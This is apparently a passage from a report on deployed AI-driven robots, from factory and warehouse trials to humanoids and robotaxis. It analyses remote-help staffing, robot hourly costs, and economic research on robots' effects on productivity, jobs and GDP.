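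| Recordings at the factory | Episodes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First round | 693 | Few bags, contents settled at one end, every bag easy to grasp |
| Second round | 199 | Robot has to move some bags before it can grasp them |
| Third round | 1,401 | Full bins of jumbled bags, as in production |
| Recovery | 242 | Failed grasps, several bags at once, poor placement |

In the final trials, the robot emptied a bin of 30 randomly placed bags and had one minute for each. Zhu and colleagues write that success rates "did not meet expectations" but don't give a final rate. They describe what went wrong in the two trials that matched production conditions.

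| Error | Share of failed attempts |
|---|---|
| Contents of the bag left on top of the product | 65% |
| Several bags picked up at once | 23% |
| Bag not fully inserted | 15% |
| Poor or failed grasp | 15% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some attempts included several errors. The most common problem came near the end of the job, after the robot had found, lifted and moved a bag. Many of these attempts would have counted as successes in a laboratory test that measured only whether the bag reached the package. They failed in the factory because a cable on top of the product stops the lid from closing.

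A large share of the failures began with a poor camera view. The camera on the robot's wrist showed the space in the package from an extreme angle, and small parts sometimes lay hidden under the manual. Learning from text and images doesn't enable a model to push in a cable that no camera shows. The team suggests using the second arm's camera for another view. They also want to let a person take over during a failure, which would record how to recover from the robot's actual mistakes instead of ones staged by operators, as in Erlangen.

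The trial shows how much work a single job can take, even with a ready-made model. Robots might still be able to pack these bags, since the trial was short and the model was already a generation behind Physical Intelligence's newest.

### Packing orders and folding laundry

Two companies with robots at customers' sites report better results. Ultra's robots pack online orders in US warehouses, and Weave's fold clothes in a San Francisco laundromat. Both companies wrote about their experience for Physical Intelligence (2026), whose π0.6 model they use. They also employ remote staff who step in when a robot has trouble.

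A single continuous recording shows one of Ultra's robots packing real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If the shift lasted eight hours, people had to help for about 17 minutes. A full shift is much better evidence than a short clip, but Ultra chose the shift, so others may have gone worse.

An autonomy rate also doesn't show how often a person had to help. Those 17 minutes could be one long jam or about 100 corrections of ten seconds each, in which case the robot would need help every five minutes or so. Nor does the rate measure success, since a robot could fail at one order in ten and still work without help 96% of the time if a person could correct each failure quickly.

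Weave's account gives a clearer idea of what improves a robot. Physical Intelligence trained two versions of π0.6 to fold laundry, one of which had also learned from Weave's recordings during its earlier, general training. That version needed 50% fewer interventions per load and had 42% fewer runs of missed grasps. Ultra's robots also packed more items per hour when the general training included Ultra's data. These are relative gains, so a robot that went from 20 interventions per load to ten would still need a lot of attention.

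Comparisons over time can mislead if the workplace changes too. *KinetIQ Ascend*, by the industrial robot maker Humanoid, describes a training run in which the robot's average reward, essentially its success rate, rose from about 0.6 to 0.75. Humanoid had also used an unchanged copy of the original policy for about a tenth of the attempts. The copy's average reward rose just as much, so the training had achieved nothing. A warehouse might likewise report fewer interventions after a software update only because its mix of products has become easier to handle.

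Using the same check, Humanoid found real gains on other tasks after a few days of practice. The success rate for picking an item from a cluttered container and handing it to a person rose from 80% to 98%, and throughput rose by 85%. The company's target is a 99.9% success rate. A robot that repeats a task 1,000 times a day fails 20 times at 98%, compared with once at 99.9%.

By October 2026, developers were trying Physical Intelligence's models on a wider range of jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) shows an autonomous wheel loader in Utah filling a dump truck with nobody in the cab, as well as robots in kitchens and a dairy. Much as Siemens had, developers tested their robots and then collected data on the failures. Some had trouble with network connections, because most of the robots relied on a model running in a data centre. Ultra says its robots earn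 revenue, but Physical Intelligence reportedly had none yet (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

### How many robots one person can help

Remote help changes the work rather than removing it, and the autonomy rate sets a limit on how much labour the robots can save. If a robot works unaided for a share *a* of the time, one person can help at most

1/(1 − *a*) robots.

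By this calculation, one helper can support 27 robots at 96.4% autonomy but only 12 at 92%, so a drop of 4.4 percentage points more than doubles the number of helpers a company needs.

Both numbers are based on each call beginning just as the previous one ends. In practice, some calls overlap, so robots have to wait. The table uses a standard formula for machines that share one repairer, based on the assumption that calls come at random and some take much longer than others.

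| Autonomy if help is immediate | Robots per helper | Share of time the helper is busy | Robots waiting, on average | Actual share of time robots work unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.4% | 27 | 87% | 3.0 | 86% |
| 96.4% | 15 | 52% | 0.5 | 93% |
| 92% | 12 | 82% | 1.7 | 79% |
| 92% | 7 | 53% | 0.4 | 87% |

When one helper looks after 27 robots, three are usually idle while the helper deals with another. Cutting the group to 15 nearly eliminates the waiting, but the company needs almost twice as many helpers. A large company can do better by putting its helpers in one team, because somebody is more likely to be free when a robot needs help. A two-minute stop may not matter in a laundry, but on a production line a stopped robot can hold up everyone after it.

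When a robot calls for human help, the length of the call matters as much as the number of calls. Markus Wulfmeier, chief scientist of the warehouse robot company Nomagic, said that the economics often collapse if a robot needs a person even once an hour (Kahn, 2026, *Nomagic’s new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success*). That seems too pessimistic for short remote calls. If each call takes a minute, one person could cover up to 60 robots at one call an hour. If each takes five minutes because someone has to walk across the warehouse, the limit is 12. Remote staff can guide a gripper to a better position, but they can't retrieve a parcel that has fallen behind a conveyor unless a robot can reach it.

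### Warehouse robots at Nomagic and Amazon

Nomagic's robots pick and pack orders for Brack.Alltron, a large Swiss online retailer. Nomagic used its vision-language-action model only for the most common situations in which a robot got stuck and called for help. This roughly halved the rate of interventions caused by the robots. Total human work probably fell by less, because people also step in for other reasons. For example, if robots caused half of all interventions, the total would fall by a quarter.

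Halving the number of calls doubles the number of robots each person can help, as long as the calls don't become longer. Brack.Alltron's founder said the robots could now run autonomous shifts at night and on Sundays. These shifts may be worth more to the retailer than a small increase in speed, because they let it prepare for busy periods without asking people to work those hours.

Nomagic told Kahn that its models don't yet reach 99.9% success on their own. The company's older, conventional software checks their output for errors and enforces safety rules. If the model makes a mistake in 5% of attempts, and the older software catches 98% of those mistakes in time to correct them, only one attempt in 1,000 ends in an uncorrected mistake. Goldberg proposes a similar combination of learned models and conventional engineering.

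Nomagic's robots make about two million picks a month for the fashion retailer Zalando alone, so even a 99.9% success rate would leave about 2,000 failed picks a month. A person could handle 2,000 misplaced shirts fairly easily, but the same number of broken bottles or wrong medicines would be a serious problem.

Amazon has far more robots than any of these companies, but AI directly controls how objects are handled in only a small part of the fleet. The company deployed its millionth robot in July 2025 (Francis, 2025, *Amazon marks deployment of 1 millionth robot*). By December 2026, a new AI model with 62 billion parameters was running on 500 robots, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. If Amazon still had one million robots, that would be one in 2,000.

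Amazon also uses generative AI to direct robots that already work well. Its DeepFleet model assigns jobs to mobile robots and routes them around congestion. Amazon Science's *Amazon builds first foundation model for multirobot coordination* reports that this makes the company's use of its robots 10% more efficient. DeepFleet raises the output of physical work by processing information about the robots' locations, without improving their ability to handle objects. A company that already owns a large fleet can get this gain from software alone, whereas a new kind of robot arm has to replace existing equipment or be installed beside it.

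Amazon's Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, shows why a launch isn't a record of use. Amazon introduced it in October 2025. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology* (Greenawalt, 2025) described its benefits for workers, but an update about four months later, in February 2026, states that Amazon no longer uses Blue Jay in operations. Amazon still uses the underlying technology elsewhere.

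In June 2026, Amazon presented an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational instructions, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026). Tech Times' *Amazon Unveils Conversational Proteus Warehouse Robot in €10B Europe Push* (2026) identifies the robot as Proteus and says it is planned for Europe in 2027. Instructing a robot in ordinary words could save staff time when plans change, but it doesn't make the robot move carts faster.

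### Humanoid orders, shipments and pilots

Companies' announcements about humanoid robots can refer to plans, orders, shipments or robots already at work. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) describes one of the larger plans. GXO, a logistics company that has worked with Apptronik since 2024, will start new trials of Apptronik's Apollo robot in 2027, for jobs such as picking items and moving containers. The companies intend to introduce up to 1,000 robots over four years, beginning in North America in late 2027, but only if the robots meet agreed targets for performance and safety. The agreement shows serious interest, but not that 1,000 robots are at work.

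Agility Robotics, another American maker, is at a similar stage with some of its new customers. It has a commercial agreement to put its Digit robots in AGCO's Kansas farm equipment factory in 2027, according to HumanoidMegaHub. AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI* reports that another company, Asylon, will test Digit in aircraft inspections at a US Air Force base under an 18-month contract. A commercial contract is a better sign than a test because the customer has decided to pay for work, but neither provides a measure of that work yet.

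Shipments are larger, but ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) gives three different estimates for the first half of 2026. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide, Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100, and a Chinese industry alliance claimed that Chinese companies alone had shipped over 30,000. The estimates may differ partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a humanoid. All three imply rapid growth, and Counterpoint's total was nearly four times that of a year earlier.

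Almost all humanoid robots come from China, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026) reports that the two largest makers, Agibot and Unitree, shipped about 9,700 and just over 7,000 in the first half of 2026. UBTECH, which sells mainly to car and electronics factories, delivered about 1,000. It raised its 2026 shipment target for its Walker S robots from 2,000–3,000 to 5,000, so it would have to deliver at least 4,000 of them in the second half.

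Most shipped humanoids don't do the work that factories and warehouses need. The table applies 杨's breakdown of Counterpoint's figures to a total of 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments, first half of 2026 | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, research, education and data collection | Over 60% | Over 13,000 |
| Guiding visitors and serving shoppers | About 19% | 4,200 |
| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
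| Warehouses and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

Fewer than one in five of the robots went to a factory or warehouse. Some of the others still provide a service that people pay for. In China, for example, customers rent humanoids to perform at events, though dancing on a stage requires balance but little skill in handling objects. A robot in a data-collection centre may move all day and produce only recordings, which become useful if they help a later robot do the job.

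Companies shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000, and robots in parks, shops and other public places still accounted for most of the growth, according to 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026). Sales have grown faster than the number of industrial jobs the robots can do well.

Agibot's wheeled G2 robots work on production lines that make consumer electronics and car parts. Another Chinese company, Galbot, says one of its robots has passed acceptance checks on a line at the battery maker CATL. Passing means that the robot met the customer's requirements. To know how much the robot contributes, CATL would also have to count its hours, its output and the help it needs.

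At BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, robots made by Figure move parts from containers to trolleys. They can walk, grasp the parts and pull the trolley. Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* reports that BMW's logistics vice-president, Ulrich Wieland, said in August 2026 that "they're still slower than humans", though he stressed that they were improving quickly. This customer's statement is more informative than a maker's video, since BMW has little reason to play down the robots' speed.

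A robot can make up for some of its slowness by working longer hours. Suppose a humanoid works at half a person's pace. If it runs for 16 hours a day, it does as much as one person in an eight-hour shift. If charging, repairs and lack of suitable work limit it to four hours, it does a quarter as much. A thousand shipped humanoids with the same abilities could therefore do the work of 1,000 people or 250, depending on how many hours they run.

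Legs may not be worth adding to factory robots. Ben Armstrong of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told the New York Times, as quoted by Carscoops, that a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs. Car factories already have many of these machines, and General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs. A humanoid makes more sense where one robot has to do several jobs in a space designed for people, but only if it can switch between jobs without weeks of new training.

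### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are probably the most developed automated service that works in public. Passengers pay for a ride in a car with no driver, so the company has to complete the whole job under ordinary conditions. Wulfmeier blames rare situations for the long delay in self-driving cars, and expects the same difficulty with warehouse robots. A car may drive past thousands of ordinary roadworks before it encounters a police officer directing traffic the wrong way down a one-way street.

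Driving is in some ways easier than packing. A car mostly has to avoid touching things, whereas a robot hand has to touch them in the right place with the right force. The car's computer also controls little more than steering, acceleration and braking, and many robotaxis on the same streets can learn from one another's recordings. A packing workstation is much simpler than a city, but a robot handling a folded shirt or a tangle of transparent bags has to deal with more physical possibilities.

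The safety standard is far higher, because a mistake can kill someone. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive well over 200 million miles without a death to give good statistical evidence that it was safer than that average. Less serious crashes happen more often, so they provide evidence sooner. For a fair comparison, researchers have to account for where and when the cars drive, since a fleet that avoids motorways or snow faces different risks from the average driver.

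Remote assistance suits driving well. When a robotaxi can't tell whether a lane is closed, a person can look through its cameras and answer while the car keeps control of its steering and brakes. If each car needed 20 seconds of advice an hour, one helper could cover at most 180 cars. But if a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights, dozens of cars may need an answer at once, so a company can't plan its staff around the average day. Some problems also need a person on the street, such as a door left open by a passenger or a damaged car blocking the road.

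For this reason, the number of cars or trips is a poor measure of labour saved. A city comparing robotaxis with ordinary taxis would also have to count the people who advise, clean, charge, repair and recover the cars. A taxi driver does several of these jobs between passengers, and someone still has to do them when the car has no driver.

### What the more successful jobs have in common

| Job | What varies | Usual cost of a mistake | Who or what helps |
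|---|---|---|---|
| Packing orders (Ultra) | Products, packaging, customers' procedures | Repacking an order | Remote staff |
| Folding laundry (Weave) | Size, shape and fabric of clothes | Folding something again | Remote staff |
| Picking orders (Nomagic) | Products and their positions | A delay or a wrong item | Older software and people |
| Packing accessory bags (Siemens) | Position and contents of jumbled bags | Packing a bag again | Nobody during the final trials |
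| Carrying passengers (robotaxis) | Nearly everything on the road | Possibly an injury or a death | Remote staff and people on the street |

The warehouse and laundry robots repeat one kind of job many times, usually in the same place. People or software can catch most of their mistakes before they do much harm. The companies also get far more useful recordings from ordinary work than a project team can make. Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters, for example, have produced 200,000 hours of recordings, 20,000 times as much as Siemens recorded in Erlangen.

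Yet the Siemens job looks suitable by almost all of these standards. It was a single task at a fixed workstation, and a badly packed bag does little harm. Like Ultra's robot, the Siemens robot packed goods using a model from Physical Intelligence. The important differences are probably the amount of data, the newer model, the tight space for the bag, and the remote staff. Ultra's robot could make an error, get help and continue, so the shift still counted as a success. Siemens tested whether its robot could finish each bag alone in a minute. With a remote helper, the same robot might have kept a packing line running, though perhaps not at a useful speed.

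Robotaxis are the exception to the rule that companies automate jobs where mistakes have minor consequences. They suggest that companies can also automate a job with serious risks if they have enough data and the machine can usually stop safely when it may not be able to handle a situation. A car can often pull over, but a robot halfway through lifting a patient out of bed can't safely stop, and letting go would be worse.

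Published cases probably make robots look more successful than they are on average, because companies have little reason to write about failed pilots. Blue Jay's end appears in a brief note above the original announcement. Siemens published a list of its errors, which is useful because another factory with transparent bags can now check its camera views before it records ten hours of demonstrations.

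## Productivity effects and hourly cost of robots

Most workplace robots don't use generative AI. Factories worldwide were using 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), and most repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance. Economists therefore have decades of data on what happens when machines take over physical work.

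The data are hard to interpret because companies that buy robots differ from those that don't. Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2021) found in *Robots and Firms* that Spanish manufacturers were more likely to adopt robots if they were already performing well. In a simple comparison of factories with and without robots, the effects of good managers or growing markets would look like effects of the robots.

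### Industries in 17 countries

The best-known estimate of robots' effect on productivity comes from *Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018), which covers industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. Graetz and Michaels combined records of robot deliveries with data on each industry's output, labour and capital, as described in an earlier presentation, *Robots at Work* (Graetz, 2015). They then tested whether productivity grew more in industries that added more robots relative to their labour.

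Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5% over the 14 years studied. Robots also raised total factor productivity and lowered prices, so industries gained more than they would have from just spending more on machines. They found no significant fall in total employment.

Cause and effect could run the other way, since an industry with rising productivity has more money for robots. Robohub's *Estimating the impact of robots on productivity and employment* describes how Graetz and Michaels dealt with this. They listed the tasks that industrial robots now perform and measured how common those tasks were in each industry before robots were widespread. An industry with many welders, for example, would later have more use for robots than one with many sales staff. Graetz and Michaels then used only the growth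 in robots that these older task patterns predicted. A capable manager who bought robots in 2000 could not have changed what the industry's workers did long before, so the estimate leaves out the effect of such choices. Economists call this kind of predictor an instrumental variable, or instrument.

The method gives the wrong answer if industries with many replaceable tasks became more productive for another reason, such as cheaper computers. In a critique also called *Robots at work*, Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) warned that higher values of one instrument did not always go with more robots. Unlike Graetz and Michaels, they concluded that robots reduced wages.

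An earlier version of the critique, *Robots at work*, shows how much the result depends on a few industries. The typical industry added only 0.087 more robots per million hours worked than one near the bottom of the ranking, while an industry near the top added 7.8 more than the typical one. The estimate therefore mostly compares a few heavily automated industries with many that hardly use robots. These groups also differ in other ways, so the estimate is better evidence that robots raised productivity than of how much they raised it.

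### Jobs and wages in US areas

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, studied employment and wages in US commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. They estimated how many robots each area should have gained, given its mix of industries and each industry's advances in robotics, rather than ranking areas by how many robots local firms bought. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017), in *Robots and jobs*, used 19 industries for this calculation.

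Suppose one industry adds ten robots per 1,000 workers and the others add none. An area where that industry employs 30% of workers has an expected gain of three robots per 1,000 workers, while an area where it employs 5% has an expected gain of 0.5. These figures don't depend on how well the local factory is run.

*Robots and Jobs* finds that one more robot per 1,000 workers reduced the share of people with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. By that estimate, employment would fall by 0.5 points more in the more industrial of the two areas compared. Before 1990, the areas that later gained the most robots had followed similar trends to other areas, so an existing decline probably doesn't explain the result. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* reports that each robot replaced about 6.6 jobs locally but 3.3 across the country, because cheaper goods helped other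 industries and places.

Productivity can rise while employment falls. If a factory used to need 100 workers and now makes the same number of products with 90 workers and some robots, output per worker has risen by 11%, but ten people have to find other work. How quickly they find it affects whether the wider economy gains.

The job losses may also be temporary. *Robots are not always bad for employment and wages* (Sequeira, Garrido and Santos, 2020) used data on US commuting zones from 1990 to 2007 and found that robots' effect on employment became positive once industry used enough of them. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Chung and Lee that applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's method to more recent years and also found that the effect eventually became positive.

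### Firms that adopted robots

Koch and colleagues followed Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. VoxEU's *Robots and firms* explains that they compared changes at firms that adopted robots with changes at firms that did not, giving more weight to non-adopters that had resembled the adopters beforehand. A growing exporter that bought a robot was thus compared mainly with growing exporters that had not.

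Koch and colleagues found that robots raised a firm's output by 20–25% and its employment by about 10% within four years, so output per worker rose by roughly 9–14%. Some of that increase could reflect extra machinery. But Koch and Manuylov (2022), in *Measuring the Technological Bias of Robot Adoption*, used similar Spanish data to separate the sources of growth, and concluded that robots made labour more productive and also raised the output firms got from all their inputs combined.

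Weighting similar firms more heavily corrects only for differences that appear in the data. A company that has just won a large order may buy a robot to fulfil it, but its output would have grown even without the robot. The true effect may therefore be smaller than estimated.

Economists also cannot add up the gains at firms that adopt robots to get the effect on a country. Koch and colleagues found substantial job losses at firms without robots, as workers moved to firms that had them. If a firm with robots sells 25 more machines a month and its rivals sell 20 fewer, the industry's output grows by only five machines a month.

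Firm-level research in other countries generally shows a similar pattern, according to Eggleston and colleagues. Firms that adopt robots produce more and employ more people in total, but they employ fewer production workers and spend a smaller share of their income on labour. AlphaGalileo's *The use of robots increases productivity in SMEs* reports that robots also raised productivity in small and medium-sized Spanish firms but did not directly increase their exports. Exporters are more likely to adopt robots, which is another reason not to attribute every difference between firms with and without robots to the robots themselves.

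### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Nearly all of this research concerns manufacturing. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024) extended it to in-person service by surveying Japanese nursing homes in early 2020 and in 2022. Repeated surveys let researchers examine changes within each home, which removes the effect of lasting differences between homes, such as location.

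According to ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024), productivity and revenue rose by 2% after nursing homes adopted robots, and pressure ulcers fell by 26%. Bedridden residents can develop these ulcers if nobody moves them often enough. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers report that homes with twice as many monitoring robots had about 3% more caregivers. However, robots that helped residents move were associated with more falls. These associations don't prove that robots caused the changes, because a home with an ambitious new manager might both buy robots and improve its care.

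Eggleston and colleagues used differences in government subsidies to better isolate the causal effect of robots. In 2017, Japanese prefectures planned to subsidise between 0 and 1.16 robots per nursing home, although they faced similar shortages of care workers. The researchers used the planned number as an instrument for robot adoption, because a home's management has little influence on it. Of the 857 homes they studied, 26% had at least one robot.

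Their estimates imply that robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and nurses by 39%, entirely among staff on part-time or other flexible contracts. Managers were also less likely to call staff retention a problem. The staffing effect seems too large. It would mean about 12 extra care workers at the average home, yet the most common robots just monitored residents, such as by detecting when someone got out of bed. Estimates made without the instrument show only 3–8% more staff at homes with robots.

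Robots had no significant effect on revenue growth, perhaps because most homes were nearly full. If total staff rose by 26%, as the researchers estimate, and the number of residents stayed the same, residents per worker would fall by about a fifth. Whether productivity also fell would depend on the new staff's hours, which the survey did not record, and on how much care improved.

### Where robots are

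Factories installed just over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. The International Federation of Robotics expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

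China's share was 59%, but it also has a huge manufacturing workforce. South Korea has the most robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, with 1,066, followed by Singapore with 873 and Germany with 469, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Press Releases* (2026). The world average is 152, or about one robot for every 66 employees.

A few industries buy most robots. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that electronics firms in China installed 96,400 robots, carmakers 78,900, and metal and machinery firms 78,700, together 72% of the country's total. In the United States, carmakers installed 13,500 of about 38,000, according to preliminary figures in the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026).

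Robots for professional use outside manufacturing are a smaller market. Suppliers shipped almost 250,000 of them in 2025, and nearly half were for transport and logistics. Moving a cart along a corridor is much easier to automate than helping someone get dressed.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Car and electronics factories make similar products in large numbers, so they can spread the cost of a robot over many hours of the same work. The hourly cost is:

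cost per robot-hour = price ÷ hours worked over its lifetime + maintenance and energy + human supervision

A robot may be slower than a person, so buyers also need the cost of getting as much done as a worker does in an hour:

cost per worker-hour of output = cost per robot-hour ÷ speed relative to a worker

The speed should count only acceptable work. A robot that moves as fast as a person but has to redo half of its items works at half the person's speed.

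A hypothetical robot costs $100,000 and lasts 20,000 hours, or five years of two-shift work, so its purchase price works out to $5 an hour. Maintenance and energy add $2 an hour and supervision adds $3, for a total of $10. If the robot works at half a person's speed, it costs $20 to do what a person does in an hour. The table shows how that cost changes when one input at a time is twice as unfavourable.

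| Change | Cost per robot-hour | Cost per worker-hour of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 | $20 |
| Maintenance and energy double | $12 | $24 |
| Supervision doubles | $13 | $26 |
| Price doubles, or lifetime halves | $15 | $30 |
| Speed falls from half to a quarter | $10 | $40 |

Speed matters most because it affects the whole sum, while each other input is only one part of it. But the cost of supervision can vary far more than twofold. The $3 an hour for supervising each robot would pay for one helper at $30 an hour to look after ten robots. If each helper can look after only two, supervision costs $15 an hour per robot, and a worker-hour of output costs $44. The autonomy rates that warehouse companies report therefore matter to buyers as much as a discount on the robot.

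The robot's price also leaves out integration, the work of fitting it into a workplace. For its bag-packing trial, Siemens had to make special fingertips, install lights and record demonstrations for two weeks. If integration costs as much as the hypothetical robot, the buyer spends $200,000, and a worker-hour of output costs $30. If the robot is also out of service for a fifth of its scheduled hours while the other costs continue, the figure rises to $37.50, almost twice the original estimate. The International Federation of Robotics expects easier programming and system integration to lower such costs.

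### Model fees and rent

The computing needed to control a robot can cost more than the robot. Playground reports that the best general-purpose language model cost $115 and took 30 minutes per completed task, or $230 an hour. That would raise the hourly cost of the hypothetical robot, before integration and downtime, from $10 to $240.

The robot succeeded in only one attempt in ten. Compared with a person who always finishes the task in the time the robot takes for one attempt, it works at a tenth of the speed, and matching an hour of that person's work costs $2,400. With perfect reliability it would still cost $240, so the model would also have to become cheaper or faster to compete with most workers. Specialised policies that can run on a desktop graphics card, such as π0, avoid most of this expense.

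Companies can also rent robots. GXO's plan for Apollo humanoids uses a model called Robotics-as-a-Service, Robotics & Automation News reports. A customer can work out the highest rent worth paying:

highest monthly rent = hours used per month × (speed × hourly cost of a worker − hourly cost of supervision)

Assuming the rent includes maintenance and energy, a robot works 4,000 hours a year (about 333 a month), a worker costs $30 an hour, and supervising the robot costs $3 an hour, a robot that works at half a person's speed is worth up to $4,000 a month. At a quarter of a person's speed, it is worth up to $1,500. At a tenth, it is worth nothing, because supervising it costs as much as the work it does. Renting avoids the risk of buying a machine that soon becomes outdated, but it doesn't make a very slow robot worthwhile.

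### Why a robot that works may not pay

As *Robots & the Workplace of the Future* points out, companies don't automate every task they could. Their decisions also depend on their size and location, the cost of the technology, and how long it takes to recover the investment.

The next table uses the $200,000 installation without downtime. The robot works 4,000 hours a year at half a person's speed, so it does as much as a person would in 2,000 hours. Upkeep and supervision cost $20,000 a year, and the robot wears out after five years.

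| Hourly cost of a worker | Yearly saving on labour | Saving after running costs | Time to recover $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $30,000 | $10,000 | 20 years |
| $30 | $60,000 | $40,000 | 5 years |
| $50 | $100,000 | $80,000 | 2.5 years |

A robot that is a good investment where workers cost $50 an hour would make a large loss where they cost $15. A small firm that runs only one shift would take twice as long to recover its money, even with expensive workers. The International Federation of Robotics expects new factories in high-wage countries to increase demand for robots. Wages only partly explain demand, since China installs far more robots than richer countries. The federation also credits China's national robotics strategy and expects labour shortages there to keep demand growing.

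Care work is low-paid, and its tasks are hard to automate. Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, barely above the average minimum wage of 902 yen. Prefectures typically paid half the price of a care robot, up to 100,000 yen. At that wage, a robot costing 200,000 yen (about $2,000) would have to save 207 hours of work to pay for itself, or 104 hours with the subsidy. For a robot costing a million yen, the subsidy would only reduce the hours needed from 1,036 to 933.

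Even then, most homes get their money back only if they cut paid hours, because the government sets their prices and they have few empty beds to fill. If staff spend the saved time on residents instead, care improves but the home earns no more. Easier recruitment and lower staff turnover may be worth more to a home than the hours saved.

Varied work is expensive to automate because each task may need its own integration but provide few hours of use. Suppose a garage spends the same $200,000 on a robot that can only change brake pads, and has 400 hours of this work a year. Over ten years, the robot works 4,000 hours, so purchase and integration alone cost $50 an hour. If it works at half a mechanic's speed, the work a mechanic does in an hour costs $110, including upkeep and supervision. If the robot could do ten such tasks without further integration, it would work 4,000 hours a year and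 that cost would fall to $30. A general-purpose robot policy could therefore make repair work much cheaper to automate even if the robot got no faster, as long as it didn't need more supervision each time the task changed.

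## What limits on physical automation mean for the whole economy

Robots are still too slow or too expensive for most repair, construction and care work. Economists mostly use two calculations to estimate how much this holds back the whole economy. One multiplies the share of work that AI affects by the saving on that work. The other accounts for most products needing both office work and physical work, so speeding up office work helps less and less if the physical work takes as long as before.

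### Share of work times cost saved

In 1978, the economist Charles Hulten showed that a small fall in the cost of one activity raises total factor productivity by the percentage saving multiplied by the activity's share of the economy. If a country spends 5% of its GDP on bookkeeping and bookkeeping becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity rises by 0.5%. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out that, for a given fall in cost, this gain is the same whether AI replaces the bookkeepers or helps them.

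The best-known forecast that uses Hulten's theorem comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which first circulated in 2024. Acemoglu estimated the gain from AI over ten years by multiplying four numbers:

share of work exposed to AI × share of that work worth automating × labour cost saved × labour's share of total cost

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.0066

The result is Acemoglu's published upper limit of 0.66%, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. The 27% saving is the average of two early trials, Noy and Zhang's writing experiment (40%) and a first estimate for customer-support agents (14%). The 40% is a reduction in time, but the 14% is an increase in issues resolved per hour, which is equivalent to 12% less time per issue. Using 12% instead lowers the total only to 0.64%.

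Most of these inputs are now out of date because AI has improved since they were estimated. The exposed share came from Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks a 2023 language model could speed up. The 23% came from research on computer vision, for which a company often had to pay for a system built for one job. Companies can now subscribe to a general-purpose model instead. Both trials tested tools that predate agents. Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario uses the same formula with higher numbers.

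| | Acemoglu, over ten years | Korinek and colleagues' middle scenario, by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI could affect | 20% | 30% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 23% | 40% |
| Cost saved where AI is used | 27% | 36% |
| Labour's share of cost | 54% | 60% |
| Rise in total factor productivity | 0.66% | About 3% |

No single input doubles, but together the changes raise the result more than fourfold. GDP rises by 8.3% in this scenario, more than productivity does, because companies also invest in more machines and computers.

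Acemoglu's caution about how fast companies would adopt AI looks better supported. About 17% of US firms used any kind of AI in March 2026, according to Census Bureau figures cited in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, by Baily, Byrne and colleagues. Large companies are more likely to use it, so the share of workers at firms with AI is higher.

Neither column includes robots, but the same formula gives a rough estimate of what they would add. Hands-on workers make up 24.5% of US employment. If robots did a tenth of these workers' tasks at 30% lower cost, and the workers earned average wages, total factor productivity would rise by about 0.4% (0.6 × 0.245 × 0.1 × 0.3). Robots would have to take over much more physical work, or do it much more cheaply, to change national figures noticeably.

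### When half the work stays slow

Hulten's theorem works for small changes, but large ones alter the shares, because an activity that becomes very cheap takes up less of the economy.

Suppose half of all working time is office work, every product needs office and physical work in fixed proportions, and people can move between the two. If office work becomes 25% faster, the time needed for each product falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.5/1.25 = 0.9, so output per hour rises by 11%. Hulten's theorem gives almost the same answer, 10%. The table shows what happens as office work gets faster still.

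| Speed of office work | Output per hour | Share of time spent on physical work |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100 | 50% |
| 25% faster | 111 | 56% |
| Twice as fast | 133 | 67% |
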